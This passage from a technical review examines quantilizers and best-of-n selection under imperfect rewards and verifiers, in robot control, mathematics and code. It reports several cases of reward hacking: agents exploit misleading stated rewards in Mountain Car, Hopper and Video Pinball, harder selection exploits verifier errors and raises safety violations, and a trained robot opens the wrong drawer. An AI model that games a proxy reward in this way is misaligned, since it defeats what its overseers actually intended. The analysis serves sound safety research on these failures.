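| No limit either way | Imitating | Demonstrators' average stated reward − k |

With c = 0, the first row is Taylor's bound on harm. The extra term for c, which can be large, covers hidden benefits that the demonstrators provide and the quantilizer might lose. In the earlier example, where scores run evenly from 0 to 100 and k is half a point, the best q was 0.1 and the guarantee was 90. If some actions might also do up to 5 points of unmeasured good, the best q rises to 0.33 and the guarantee falls to 72. Once the unmeasured good could reach about 50 points, imitation has the best guarantee.

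For the second row, the theorem as printed is wrong that no strategy can guarantee more than either of the two amounts, because one of the two strategies guarantees the larger amount. Carey's proof supports the correct version, that no strategy can guarantee more than the larger amount.

Another of the theorems is that an agent's hidden loss has no limit if the agent might do something the demonstrators never do. This matters especially for robots, because a robot joint can move to any of a continuum of positions. The demonstrators have zero probability of choosing any exact position, so a controller that always takes a single best action has no guaranteed limit on its hidden loss.

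### Three games with a misleading reward

Carey tested the idea on three games, each with a stated reward that differed from the true one.

| Game | Recorded games | Stated reward | True reward | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Minus 1 for each step taken to finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper, a simulated hopping robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time before falling plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
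| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

Carey played the Mountain Car games. Carey and a student volunteer played the Hopper games, spending about four hours on them in total. (The paper's separate counts for the two Hopper players add up to 3,735.) The pinball games came from a public collection of people playing Atari. The optimizers were reinforcement learning agents trained on the stated reward.

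To build these quantilizers, Carey sorted the recorded games by stated reward and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction q. Selection therefore happens once, over whole games, rather than among proposals during play. In principle, the cap of 1/q then applies to a complete game instead of multiplying at every move.

In all three games, the optimizer earned a high stated reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers did better than the optimizer. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the plain imitator, while those with q of 0.1 or more hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. If imitation counts as a baseline, only the Hopper result supports the claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

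The theory would have predicted a different order, since Video Pinball is the only one of the three where the quantilizer has a guarantee. It has one because the omitted part is only a penalty and can never exceed zero. Carey gives two reasons why a quantilizer can fall short in practice. The guarantee assumes the full distribution of games, but the quantilizer has only a recorded sample. The trained network also only approximates the behaviour it is supposed to copy, so it can do worse than the ideal quantilizer. Both problems grow as q shrinks, because fewer recordings are left. The top 1% is about four recordings for Video Pinball, compared with 38 for Hopper.

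Quantilizing probably worked in Hopper more because of the stated reward than because of the guarantee. In the games people played, leaning further forward was correlated with going further, so the games with the most lean were also better ones. The correlation broke down only at extreme leaning, which the optimizer discovered but people didn't do. Carey concludes that quantilizing may be useful well beyond the cases the theorems cover, when the stated reward is fairly close to the true one or when an optimizer would get stuck on a poor solution.

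### Choosing among a robot's sampled actions

Many robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements of the arm and gripper. Developers train them largely by imitation, on tens or hundreds of thousands of demonstrations. The demonstrations vary in quality, and the models make characteristic mistakes of their own. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, Octo, gripping a slippery toy pepper at the wrong point, dropping a mushroom before reaching the cloth, and holding on to a piece of sushi until it fell outside the pot.

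Their remedy, V-GPS, samples several actions from the model at each step and ranks them with a value function, a network that predicts how much reward will eventually follow an action. The robot takes the top-ranked action or picks among the candidates with a softmax. Demonstrations come without rewards, so the team marked the last three steps of each one as success and trained the value function on these labels. The method needs no access to the model's weights, and the team reported improvements with five robot models.

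*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) trained the score differently. At each of many recorded moments, the team sampled actions from a robot model, grouped similar ones, and compared representatives of the groups in pairs. In each pair, the preferred action was the one closer to what the demonstrator had done. The team used the resulting 20 million comparisons, which required no human labelling, to train a verifier with 7 billion parameters.

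On a real robot, RoboMonkey works as follows:

1. It samples five actions from OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model.
2. It fits a normal distribution to the five movements and rotations, and decides by majority vote whether the gripper should be open.
3. It draws 16 candidates from that distribution.
4. It executes the candidate that the verifier scores highest, then starts again.

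Drawing from the fitted distribution takes much less computation than running the model 16 times, and the system makes about 1.5 decisions a second. It also changes the base policy, so the cap of 16 applies relative to the fitted distribution. That distribution can produce movements that the original model would rarely or never make, such as one halfway between two sensible ways round an obstacle.

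RoboMonkey succeeded in 60% of trials on four unfamiliar tasks with a real robot, compared with 35% for OpenVLA alone and 30% for OpenVLA with V-GPS. Each method had 40 trials, so the 25-point gain over OpenVLA alone has a margin of error of about 21 points. In simulations of familiar tasks, RoboMonkey's success rate averaged 47.5%, 9 points above OpenVLA's, though the team tried several numbers of candidates and reported the best result for each task. On LIBERO-Long, a set of longer simulated tasks, fine-tuning both the model and the verifier gave a success rate of 56.5%, compared with 49.8% for fine-tuning the model alone.

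Kwok and colleagues also measured how far the chosen action was from the demonstrator's as the number of samples grew. With V-GPS, the distance began to increase after eight samples, which they attribute to selection exploiting errors in the value function. With RoboMonkey, it was still falling at 64 samples, when it was 21% smaller than for OpenVLA's single most likely action. This test favors RoboMonkey because its verifier was trained to predict this distance, whereas an action chosen by V-GPS may be good even if it differs from the demonstrator's.

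The verifier in effect scores human-likeness, as Christiano's Eva did, rather than approval. With a perfect verifier, harder selection would bring the robot closer to the demonstrator's action. That removes one danger of selecting too hard, but it also means that an action better than the demonstrator's would not score higher.

In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, including human ratings, written rules, trained models and a robot model's own confidence. They found that the judgements that are easiest to obtain are the least informative about whether the robot did the task.

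### A drawer that stays shut

A score trained on people's preferences is closer to the approval described in the original proposals. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested such scores in simulation, including on an arm that has to open a drawer. The base policy for this task learned from ten scripted demonstrations, so only the approval came from people. At every step, a planner takes the base policy's next 20 planned moves, makes 256 noisy versions of that sequence, and scores each one. It then carries out the first move of the versions' weighted average. A temperature setting controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and at the lowest temperatures the method approaches best-of-256.

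One author compared 300 pairs of video clips of the arm, shown in random order, and matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs he or she could decide. The base policy alone opened the drawer in all ten runs. The planner opened it in all 20 runs with gentle selection by the reward model trained on these choices, but in none of 20 with hard selection. In one recorded episode, the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres from the handle. Hard selection with the true reward opened the drawer every time and received more reward than the base policy, so the proposals were adequate.

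The cause seems to be the 55 pairs that the author could not tell apart. When the researchers put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard selection opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used only the pairs the author had decided, again in true order, it never opened the drawer. A planner that compares 256 small variations of one plan depends on fine distinctions, which people find hardest to make.

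The usual test of a reward model, its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training, didn't reveal the problem. One model trained on 500 computer-generated labels was 88% accurate on this test, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true reward among the planner's own proposals.

Bakshi and Bose derive a simple bound that explains why this correlation matters more. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score's error among N proposals. If the system picks the top-scoring proposal, the true improvement over a random pick can fall short of the improvement in score by up to

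σ√(N − 1).

That is 3.9σ for 16 proposals and 16σ for 256. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no selection rule can guarantee any improvement.

They also tested ordinary best-of-n on single actions. With a verifier trained on 500 generated comparisons, the chosen action did worse than a random candidate once n reached 16. With 2,000 comparisons, it did better than a random candidate at every n tested. But the candidates were copies of the base policy's action with noise added, and even a perfect verifier could only recover the original action's performance. The experiment therefore shows how a poor verifier hurts performance, but it is a weak test of how much selection can help.

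The safest remedy tested was to compare 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, check how often the reward model's ranking matched the true one, and limit selection accordingly. With the reward model trained on human labels, this check made the planner stop selecting altogether, and the drawer opened in all 50 runs. But a real robot doesn't have the true ranking. When the person whose labels had trained the reward model ranked the 100 pairs instead, the planner relied too heavily on the model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the second author's rankings, it opened the drawer in all 10. Both people had called about 70% of the pairs ties, and correcting for the ties also fixed the result with the first person's rankings.

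In a separate test with 500 generated labels, applying half of them to the planner's own attempts raised the average reward under hard selection from 504 to 834. The labels then covered the situations that selection led to.

### Best-of-n steering and safety violations

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested selection on the vision-language-action model π0.5 and measured safety separately from success. They used 60 cases from the LIBERO-Safety benchmark, in which a simulated robot has to finish a task while gripping objects properly and avoiding obstacles and human hands. The cases were 20 instructions at three levels of difficulty, and they ran each one ten times per condition.

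The robot sampled n short sequences of actions, with n equal to 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75. The verifier, a physics simulator, predicted the next five control steps for each candidate and scored them with equal weight on safety and progress. The robot executed the best candidate's five steps, then chose again. To make the verifier imperfect, the researchers gave the simulator one of three faults: random errors of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly to commands, or an arm that responded too strongly. These faults affected which actions were chosen but not how the robot carried them out.

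An episode lasts up to 200 control steps and can involve 40 selections. Best-of-75 can make any single choice at most 75 times as likely as it would be without selection. These caps multiply across selections, so the cap for a whole episode is 75^40, or about 10^75, which is too large to offer any protection. Even with n = 5, the cap is about 10^28.

The table gives results over all 60 cases. "Safe completion" means the robot finished the task without violating any constraint. The last two columns give results for soft best-of-n, which picks from the 75 candidates at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores. How strongly the scores affect the probabilities was chosen separately for each fault.

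| Verifier | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Episodes with a violation, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft best-of-75 | Episodes with a violation, soft best-of-75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 49.8% | 4.5% | – | – |
| Errors in object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |

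Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely and violated a constraint in 10.3%. Selection by a faulty verifier therefore did no harm on average, but it missed most of the safety improvement that a perfect verifier would have brought. With errors in object positions, selecting from 75 candidates was hardly better than using a single one.

Some cases got much worse, which the averages don't show. On the hardest tasks near human hands, with the arm too responsive in the verifier's simulation, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The pattern persisted when the team increased the repetitions to 18. When the robot had to hand over a soda can, errors in object positions reduced success from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75, with no violations. In a task with a banana, where the simulated arm was underpowered, violations rose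 from 40% of episodes at n = 5 to 80% at n = 50. The robot always finished that task, so a test of task success alone would have missed the increase in violations.

The last two examples rest on ten episodes at each n, and Khattar and colleagues selected all of these groups after seeing the results. The examples show that more candidates can make a robot less safe, but not how often this happens. The tasks near human hands don't fit the usual pattern, in which the score rises while true value falls, because the verifier's predicted reward also fell between n = 30 and n = 75. The frying-pan task does fit, since the predicted reward of the chosen actions rose from 0.12 to 0.20 while their reward in the accurate simulator fell from just above zero to just below it.

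One precaution is to discard every candidate that the verifier predicts to be unsafe. The researchers tested this on saved decisions from 40 of the cases, using the verifier with errors in object positions. The rule still chose an unsafe action 95 times with 5 candidates per decision and 161 times with 75, because the verifier had wrongly predicted those actions to be safe. Part of the difference arose because the researchers excluded 268 decisions at n = 5 where no candidate was predicted to be safe, and none at n = 75. But a larger set of candidates also contains more of these wrong predictions, and a filter that uses the same predictions can't remove them.

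All of this took place in simulation, with errors that the researchers introduced deliberately. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a physical robot in *CriticHack*, but they studied training rather than selection. They used reinforcement learning to train a robot model to open the middle one of several drawers, with a learned reward computed from camera images. In tests on a real arm, training raised the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5%, and the rate of opening the wrong drawer from 8.3% to 24.2%. Most failed attempts achieve nothing, so opening the wrong drawer looks like progress by comparison and earns a high score. Best-of-n with the same reward would probably favour the wrong drawer for the same reason.

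Softer selection raised the safe completion rate of Khattar and colleagues' robot by at most 4.4 percentage points over ordinary best-of-75, which is within the margin of error of about 6 points for 600 episodes in each condition. Two of the soft results are higher than the perfect verifier's 49.8%. That may be chance, or it may be because even an accurate simulator predicts only five steps ahead. The best selection strength also differed between the verifier's faults, and a developer wouldn't usually know which fault the verifier had.

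The team's other remedy was to adjust the weights on safety and progress for each fault, using the accurate simulator. For the tasks near human hands, violations at n = 75 fell to 4%. But over the 57 cases not used for the adjustment, it made little difference when the simulated arm was too responsive, and when the arm was too weak, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8%. For errors in object positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, apparently because the verifier's predictions of contact were so unreliable, and violations rose slightly.

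## Repeated sampling in mathematics and code

When a robot fails at a task, it can be hard to tell whether all its candidate actions were bad or the verifier passed over a good one. These two failures are easier to separate in mathematics and programming, because researchers can compare a final answer with a known one or run a program on test cases. They can then count how often at least one proposal was correct and how often the system chose a correct one.

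Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k proposals is correct. If proposals are independent and each is correct with probability p, coverage on a single problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem in 1 of 100 attempts on average, its coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is correct) is 63% with 100 attempts and over 99.9% with 1,000. No rule that picks one of the k proposals can have a success rate higher than coverage. The proposer's failure rate is therefore 100% minus coverage, and the selector's is coverage minus the actual success rate.

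Researchers usually estimate coverage from a larger batch. If C of N answers are correct, the chance that k answers picked at random from the batch include a correct one is

1 − (N−C choose k) / (N choose k).

If two of ten answers are correct, coverage at k = 5 comes to 78%. Putting the observed 20% success rate into the first formula gives only 67%, and this method's estimates are too low on average.

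### Trained verifiers for school mathematics

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems with human-written solutions. The base policy was a GPT-3 model fine-tuned to imitate those solutions. It generated 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labelled each by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a verifier to predict these labels. For each test problem, the system generated 100 new solutions and submitted the one the verifier scored highest.

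A 6-billion-parameter imitator and a verifier of the same size together did slightly better than single answers from a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Sampling more solutions improved accuracy up to about 400 per problem and then reduced it. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, so training the score on correctness instead of preferences didn't prevent the overoptimization seen with noisy reward models.

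Choosing the answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions improved the results. With 100 solutions, a vote among the top three to five worked best, and with 3,200, a vote among about the top 30. Like a quantilizer, this avoids relying on the single highest score, but it favours the most common answer among the top-ranked solutions.

As fine-tuning continued, the imitator's single answers kept improving, but the coverage of 100 answers soon fell because the model became overconfident and its solutions less varied. The team therefore stopped after two passes through the training problems. They also found that a large imitator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning.

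### Coverage grows faster than success

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. SWE-bench Lite requires the model to fix real software issues from GitHub by editing the code. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems.

| Model and problem set | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with many attempts |
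|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

The best system at the time solved 43% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt. Repeated sampling could also be cheap. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same software framework solved 26.7% for $51. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, had used more samples, drawing up to a million programs per problem and discarding those that failed the example tests in the problem's description.

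These figures depend on what counts as correct. On SWE-bench Lite, an attempt counted as correct if it passed the tests, even if the patch was wrong in a way the tests missed. On MATH, only the final answer counted, and a model as small as Pythia-160M may have guessed many of its right answers. The researchers also read 105 GSM8K solutions in which a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had reached the correct final answer, and found sound reasoning in 96 of them. Repeated sampling also helps little when the base policy lacks the skill. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts. Further training might help, as the next section discusses.

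Coverage grows more slowly than the formula for a single problem suggests, because some problems are much harder than others. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would cover 96% of them. Ten attempts actually cover 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested.

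A different model may not help with these. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct tend to fail on the same problems. In one case, mixing them raised coverage by 1.6 points, when it would have risen by 5 points if their failures were independent.

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) relates this slow growth to the number of very hard problems. If the density of problems with success probability p is proportional to p^(α−1) near p = 0, the share still unsolved after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^−α. For language models, α is commonly below 1. With α = 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

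Even so, coverage grew faster than the system's ability to choose a right answer. Brown and colleagues tested three ways of choosing answers to MATH problems without an automatic check: taking the most common answer, taking the answer with the highest reward-model score, and holding a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the accuracy of the method that improved most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%. With 10,000 attempts, the model had produced a right answer but that method chose a wrong one for 57% of the problems.

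A majority vote can't benefit from rare successes. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and a particular wrong one 10% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick a wrong answer. The reward model could have picked a rare right answer, but it had to distinguish a few good solutions from thousands of bad ones.

Software tests have errors too. For 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same solution. If a patch passes such tests one time in ten, a system that samples many similar patches will probably get one that passes. Tests can also reject good solutions. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, some solutions listed as correct failed the tests, sometimes because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs.

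### The limit set by false positives

Suppose a share p of proposals is correct, every correct proposal passes a check, and a wrong one passes with probability ε. Then a share p of all proposals is correct and passes, and a share (1−p)ε is wrong and passes. An accepted answer is therefore correct with probability

p / (p + (1−p)ε).

The number of draws doesn't appear in this formula. If p = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, an accepted answer is correct about 50% of the time, even after a million draws. With ε = 0.001, it is correct about 91% of the time. Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 1/ε.

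Iyengar gives the general version for a system that draws N proposals and submits one of those that pass, chosen at random. If correct proposals pass with probability τ and a share s of all proposals passes, the chance that the system submits a correct answer is

(τp/s) × (1 − (1−s)^N).

The first factor is the reliability of an accepted answer, and the second is the chance that at least one answer passes. The table applies this to p = 0.01 and τ = 1.

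| Draws | Coverage | Success, ε = 0.001 | Success, ε = 0.01 | Success, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 60.9% | 43.5% | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 91.0% | 50.3% | 9.2% |

With ten draws, a check that lets through one wrong answer in 100 (ε = 0.01) works almost as well as a perfect one. Its errors become important only when the system draws enough samples to encounter them, so a short trial can make a check look much better than it will be under heavy use. About 2% of proposals pass this check, so the likelihood-ratio cap is about 50. Correct answers and the wrong answers that pass both get that full increase, which takes correct answers from 1% to 50%.

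Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that when a model regenerates a program until one passes a set of tests, false positives, which are incorrect programs that pass, put a ceiling on accuracy. They also found that the tests' false-positive rate is closely related to the accuracy of the model that writes the programs.

Iyengar confirmed that relation on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, by using more tests to find wrong programs that had passed the original ones. Among the 17 models, Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed the original tests 1.5% of the time, and GPT-4o's passed 31% of the time. A stronger model's mistakes are apparently subtler, so a developer who upgrades the model can't assume that ε stays the same. The stronger model's accepted programs are still no less reliable overall, because it also writes more correct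 ones. If the weaker model were right 10% of the time and the stronger one 90%, the formula would put the reliability of their accepted programs at 88% and 97% respectively.

Reward models showed a similar pattern. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers, but only nine did when Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed. This correction isn't available for ordinary pass/fail tests, which have no threshold to adjust.

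### Answers that took many attempts to find

If p is known for a problem, an accepted answer is equally reliable whether it came on the first attempt or the thousandth. But a system rarely knows p, and repeated failure is evidence that the problem is hard, so an answer accepted after many failures is less reliable.

Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of being right on half the problems and a 1% chance on the other half, and wrong answers pass 5% of the time. The first answer to pass is wrong 13% of the time if it comes on the first attempt, 29% if it comes on the third, and 55% if it comes on the fifth. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after four attempts even if no answer has passed. Stroebl and colleagues likewise found that the best number of attempts is often small.

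In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in real solutions. They sampled up to eight answers to each mathematics problem from the language model Qwen3-8B and compared the final answers with the reference. They then sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an answer that matched the reference and one that didn't. In the two harder groups, all the earlier attempts had failed.

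Three people with doctorates in mathematics then examined 100 matching solutions from each group without knowing which group each solution came from. Two language models judged 1,000 solutions from each group.

| Attempts needed | False positives, mathematicians | False positives, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | False positives, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
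| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The mathematicians' figures have margins of error of nine or ten points, so the difference between the first two groups could be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is clear. The model judges found far fewer false positives, although the rates they reported also rose. The 28% figure doesn't apply to easy problems in general, because the first group excluded problems on which both attempts matched.

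Most of these false positives probably had the right final answer, since they had matched the reference. The model judges had instructions to fail solutions that relied on a lucky guess or an unsupported conclusion. A student who only needs the number may not care about such errors, but they matter to someone who wants a proof or will use the solution to train another model. References can also be wrong. For one problem that required two values, the reference gave only one.

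### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

Spreading attempts over many problems also helps keep accepted answers reliable. Meir and colleagues compare two ways of working through a large pool of problems. The first keeps trying each problem until it is solved, while the second tries every unsolved problem once before retrying any. They prove that the second method solves at least as many problems on average as any other way of allocating independent attempts within the same budget. The advantage remains when the check is imperfect, as long as its false positive and false negative rates add up to less than one.

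With a perfect check, the first system needs an average of 51 attempts per solved problem on the mixture of easy and hard problems above, and the second needs about four on its first pass through a large pool. With the 5% false-positive rate, 44% of the first system's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 13% from the second system's first pass. However, the second system leaves most of the hard problems unsolved for longer.

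A developer also has to decide which model to sample from and how much to spend on checking. Iyengar proposes a planning method called SPLIT, which starts with a labelled trial, typically with 32 answers per problem. SPLIT uses the trial to estimate how difficulty varies, which problems defeat several models at once, and how often the check makes each kind of mistake. It then uses the success formula to choose a plan for new problems.

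In tests on stored answers, the best version of SPLIT for each setting came within 0.02 to 0.65 points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. For example, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH because small budgets were too small for even one of its answers. Three answers from a smaller model would have solved 36% of the problems in those cases.

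Checking can also lower the success rate when there are few attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of GitHub issues, a coding agent resolved 32.5% of issues with one attempt. When a language model had to approve the patch first, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct patches and the agent had nothing else to submit. SPLIT used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two attempts and a stricter filter for four or more.

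The method needs a trial that resembles later use, and it treats a model's attempts at a given problem as independent. It was less accurate than simple curve-fitting at predicting the success of systems that submit the highest-scoring answer. However, a planner can tolerate forecasting errors that affect all plans equally, because they don't change which plan is best.

### Combining imperfect judges

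Asking several judges would greatly reduce ε if their mistakes were independent, but they often aren't. Iyengar studied the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models.

More verdicts per answer make accepted answers more reliable only if they raise the ratio of correct to wrong answers accepted. On MATH-500, a majority of nine verdicts accepted 95.5% of correct answers, up from 93.1% with one verdict, but it also accepted 53.4% of wrong ones, up from 50.7%. Acceptance rose proportionally more for wrong answers, and the extra verdicts changed the overall success rate by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones, which raised success by 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose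 from.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a method that combines the outputs of many judges and reward models into one score. When a model with 8 billion parameters answers college-level questions from the MMLU benchmark, the fitted curves level off at 72% for majority voting, 84% for Weaver and 99% for coverage. Coverage overstates the model's ability here, because MMLU questions are multiple-choice and repeated guessing will eventually hit the right option.

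When Iyengar used Weaver's score to choose among answers from a model with 70 billion parameters, the success rate on MATH-500 was between 86% and 93%, compared with about 81% with the language-model judges. But on GPQA it was about 43%, lower than the 46% to 49% with a single verdict from one judge.

### Saving experts' time

For open research problems there may be no reference answer or test, and an expert has to make the final check. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, treat the automatic verifier as a filter that should reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting very few valid ones. If a share p of solutions is valid, the expert reads an average of

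1 + (1−p)ε / (pτ)

solutions for each valid one that gets through. This is the accepted-answer formula turned upside down, with τ again the share of valid solutions that pass.

Their method, OSVerify, uses one step to look for errors and another to check them. The first divides a solution into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. The second takes one possible error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects the solution if it is confident enough that any error is serious. Nie and colleagues reasoned that checking a specific objection is easier than finding it. They also found that collecting more votes on whole solutions soon stopped helping.

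On Putnam100, a set of competition problems, three methods using gpt-oss-120b as the verifier each rejected at most 5% of valid solutions. Voting rejected 38.4% of invalid solutions, OSVerify 70.4%, and OSVerify with a specially trained second step 89.6%. If one solution in 100 were valid, an expert would have to read about 65, 32 and 12 solutions, respectively, to find each valid one. The improvement was smaller on research-level problems, where the methods rejected 35.9%, 58.0% and 62.3% of invalid solutions.

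These results assume a correctly set rejection threshold, and setting it requires examples whose validity is already known. The method can also be sensitive to the threshold. When the researchers set it to reject no valid solutions, the untrained version with gpt-oss-120b rejected nothing on Putnam100, while the trained version rejected 85.8% of invalid solutions.

OSVerify was also tested on current research. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, and it helped another system prove three conjectures in a field related to the Langlands program. Experts confirmed the proofs. An expert who relies on such a filter sees only solutions in which the model found no serious error, so the remaining mistakes may be unusually hard to spot.

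### Formal proofs and misstated theorems

Formal proof checkers come closest to making ε zero. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A system can sample as many proofs as its compute allows, and any proof that passes proves the formal statement, unless the checker has a bug. Brown and colleagues sampled proofs this way for 130 formalized competition problems, and suggested translating ordinary mathematical problems into Lean so that more of them could be checked automatically.

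Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Suppose a theorem should apply to whole numbers n from 3 to 5, but the translation accidentally assumes that n is both less than 3 and greater than 5. No number satisfies both conditions, so any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a short proof that doesn't establish the original theorem.

Such mistakes are especially dangerous if the system translates the problem again on every attempt. Suppose 5% of translations are wrong in a way that makes the theorem easy. If proof attempts succeed half the time for these translations and 1% of the time for correct ones, then 2.5% of all attempts prove a misstated theorem and 0.95% prove the intended one. Only 28% of accepted proofs answer the original question, although all are valid, and more sampling doesn't change that share. A mathematician can avoid this by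 settling on one formal statement and reading it carefully before sampling begins, which is usually much less work than checking a long proof.

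## How far selection can go beyond the people imitated

Even with a perfect score, selection can only return something the base policy proposes. Best-of-64 was enough for WebGPT to outperform its demonstrators. The best answer in a million may be much better still, but finding it takes about a million draws.

An action with base probability p takes 1/p draws on average to appear. Suppose a proof has 30 steps, and a person would get each step right half the time. A faithful imitator completes the proof about once in a billion (2^30) attempts. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, one complete proof costs about a million dollars, even if checking is free. Doubling the proof's length squares the number of attempts and raises the cost to about a quadrillion dollars.

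### Why further draws add less and less

Where quality comes in degrees, the average gain from selection has a limit that grows very slowly with n. The limit assumes that true value is sub-Gaussian under the base policy, which means that extreme values are about as rare as in some normal distribution, or rarer. Formally, if V is the true value of a random proposal and μ is its average, there is a number σ such that for every λ

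average of exp(λ(V − μ)) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2).

For a normal distribution, σ is the standard deviation. The best of n proposals then beats the base average by at most

σ√(2 ln n)

on average. To prove this for a positive λ, note that exp(λ × gain) for the best proposal is no larger than the sum of the same quantity over all n proposals, which averages at most n·exp(λ²σ²/2). Because the exponential function curves upwards, the exponential of the average gain is no larger than this either. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ limits the average gain to (ln n)/λ + λσ²/2, which is smallest when λ = √(2 ln n)/σ.

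*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) tightens this classical limit by replacing ln n with ln n − (n−1)/n, the formula for best-of-n's KL divergence.

| n | Classical limit | Mroueh's limit | Exact average gain, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1σ | 1.7σ | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 3.0σ | 2.7σ | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 4.3σ | 4.1σ | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3σ | 5.1σ | 4.9σ |

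Doubling the classical limit requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. Suppose a columnist's drafts average 60 on an editor's scale, with a standard deviation of 5. If the score used for selection predicts the editor's ratings perfectly, the best of 100 drafts from a faithful copy of the columnist averages about 73, and the best of a million about 84. Matching a better writer whose drafts average 100 would require a gain of 40 points, or 8 standard deviations, which takes at least 80 trillion drafts.

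A cleverer selection rule doesn't help much. Mroueh shows that no policy can gain more than σ√(2 × KL divergence), and any rule with a likelihood-ratio cap of n has a KL divergence of at most ln n. The classical limit of σ√(2 ln n) therefore applies to quantilizers and thresholds too. Beirami and colleagues also cite a proof that best-of-n's trade-off between reward and KL divergence is asymptotically optimal.

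Mroueh's bounds also cover a slightly inaccurate score. If the score is off by at most ε on every proposal, best-of-n's true gain is within 2ε of its gain in score, however large n is. A large drop in quality therefore requires large errors on some proposals.

### When the best proposals are far better than the rest

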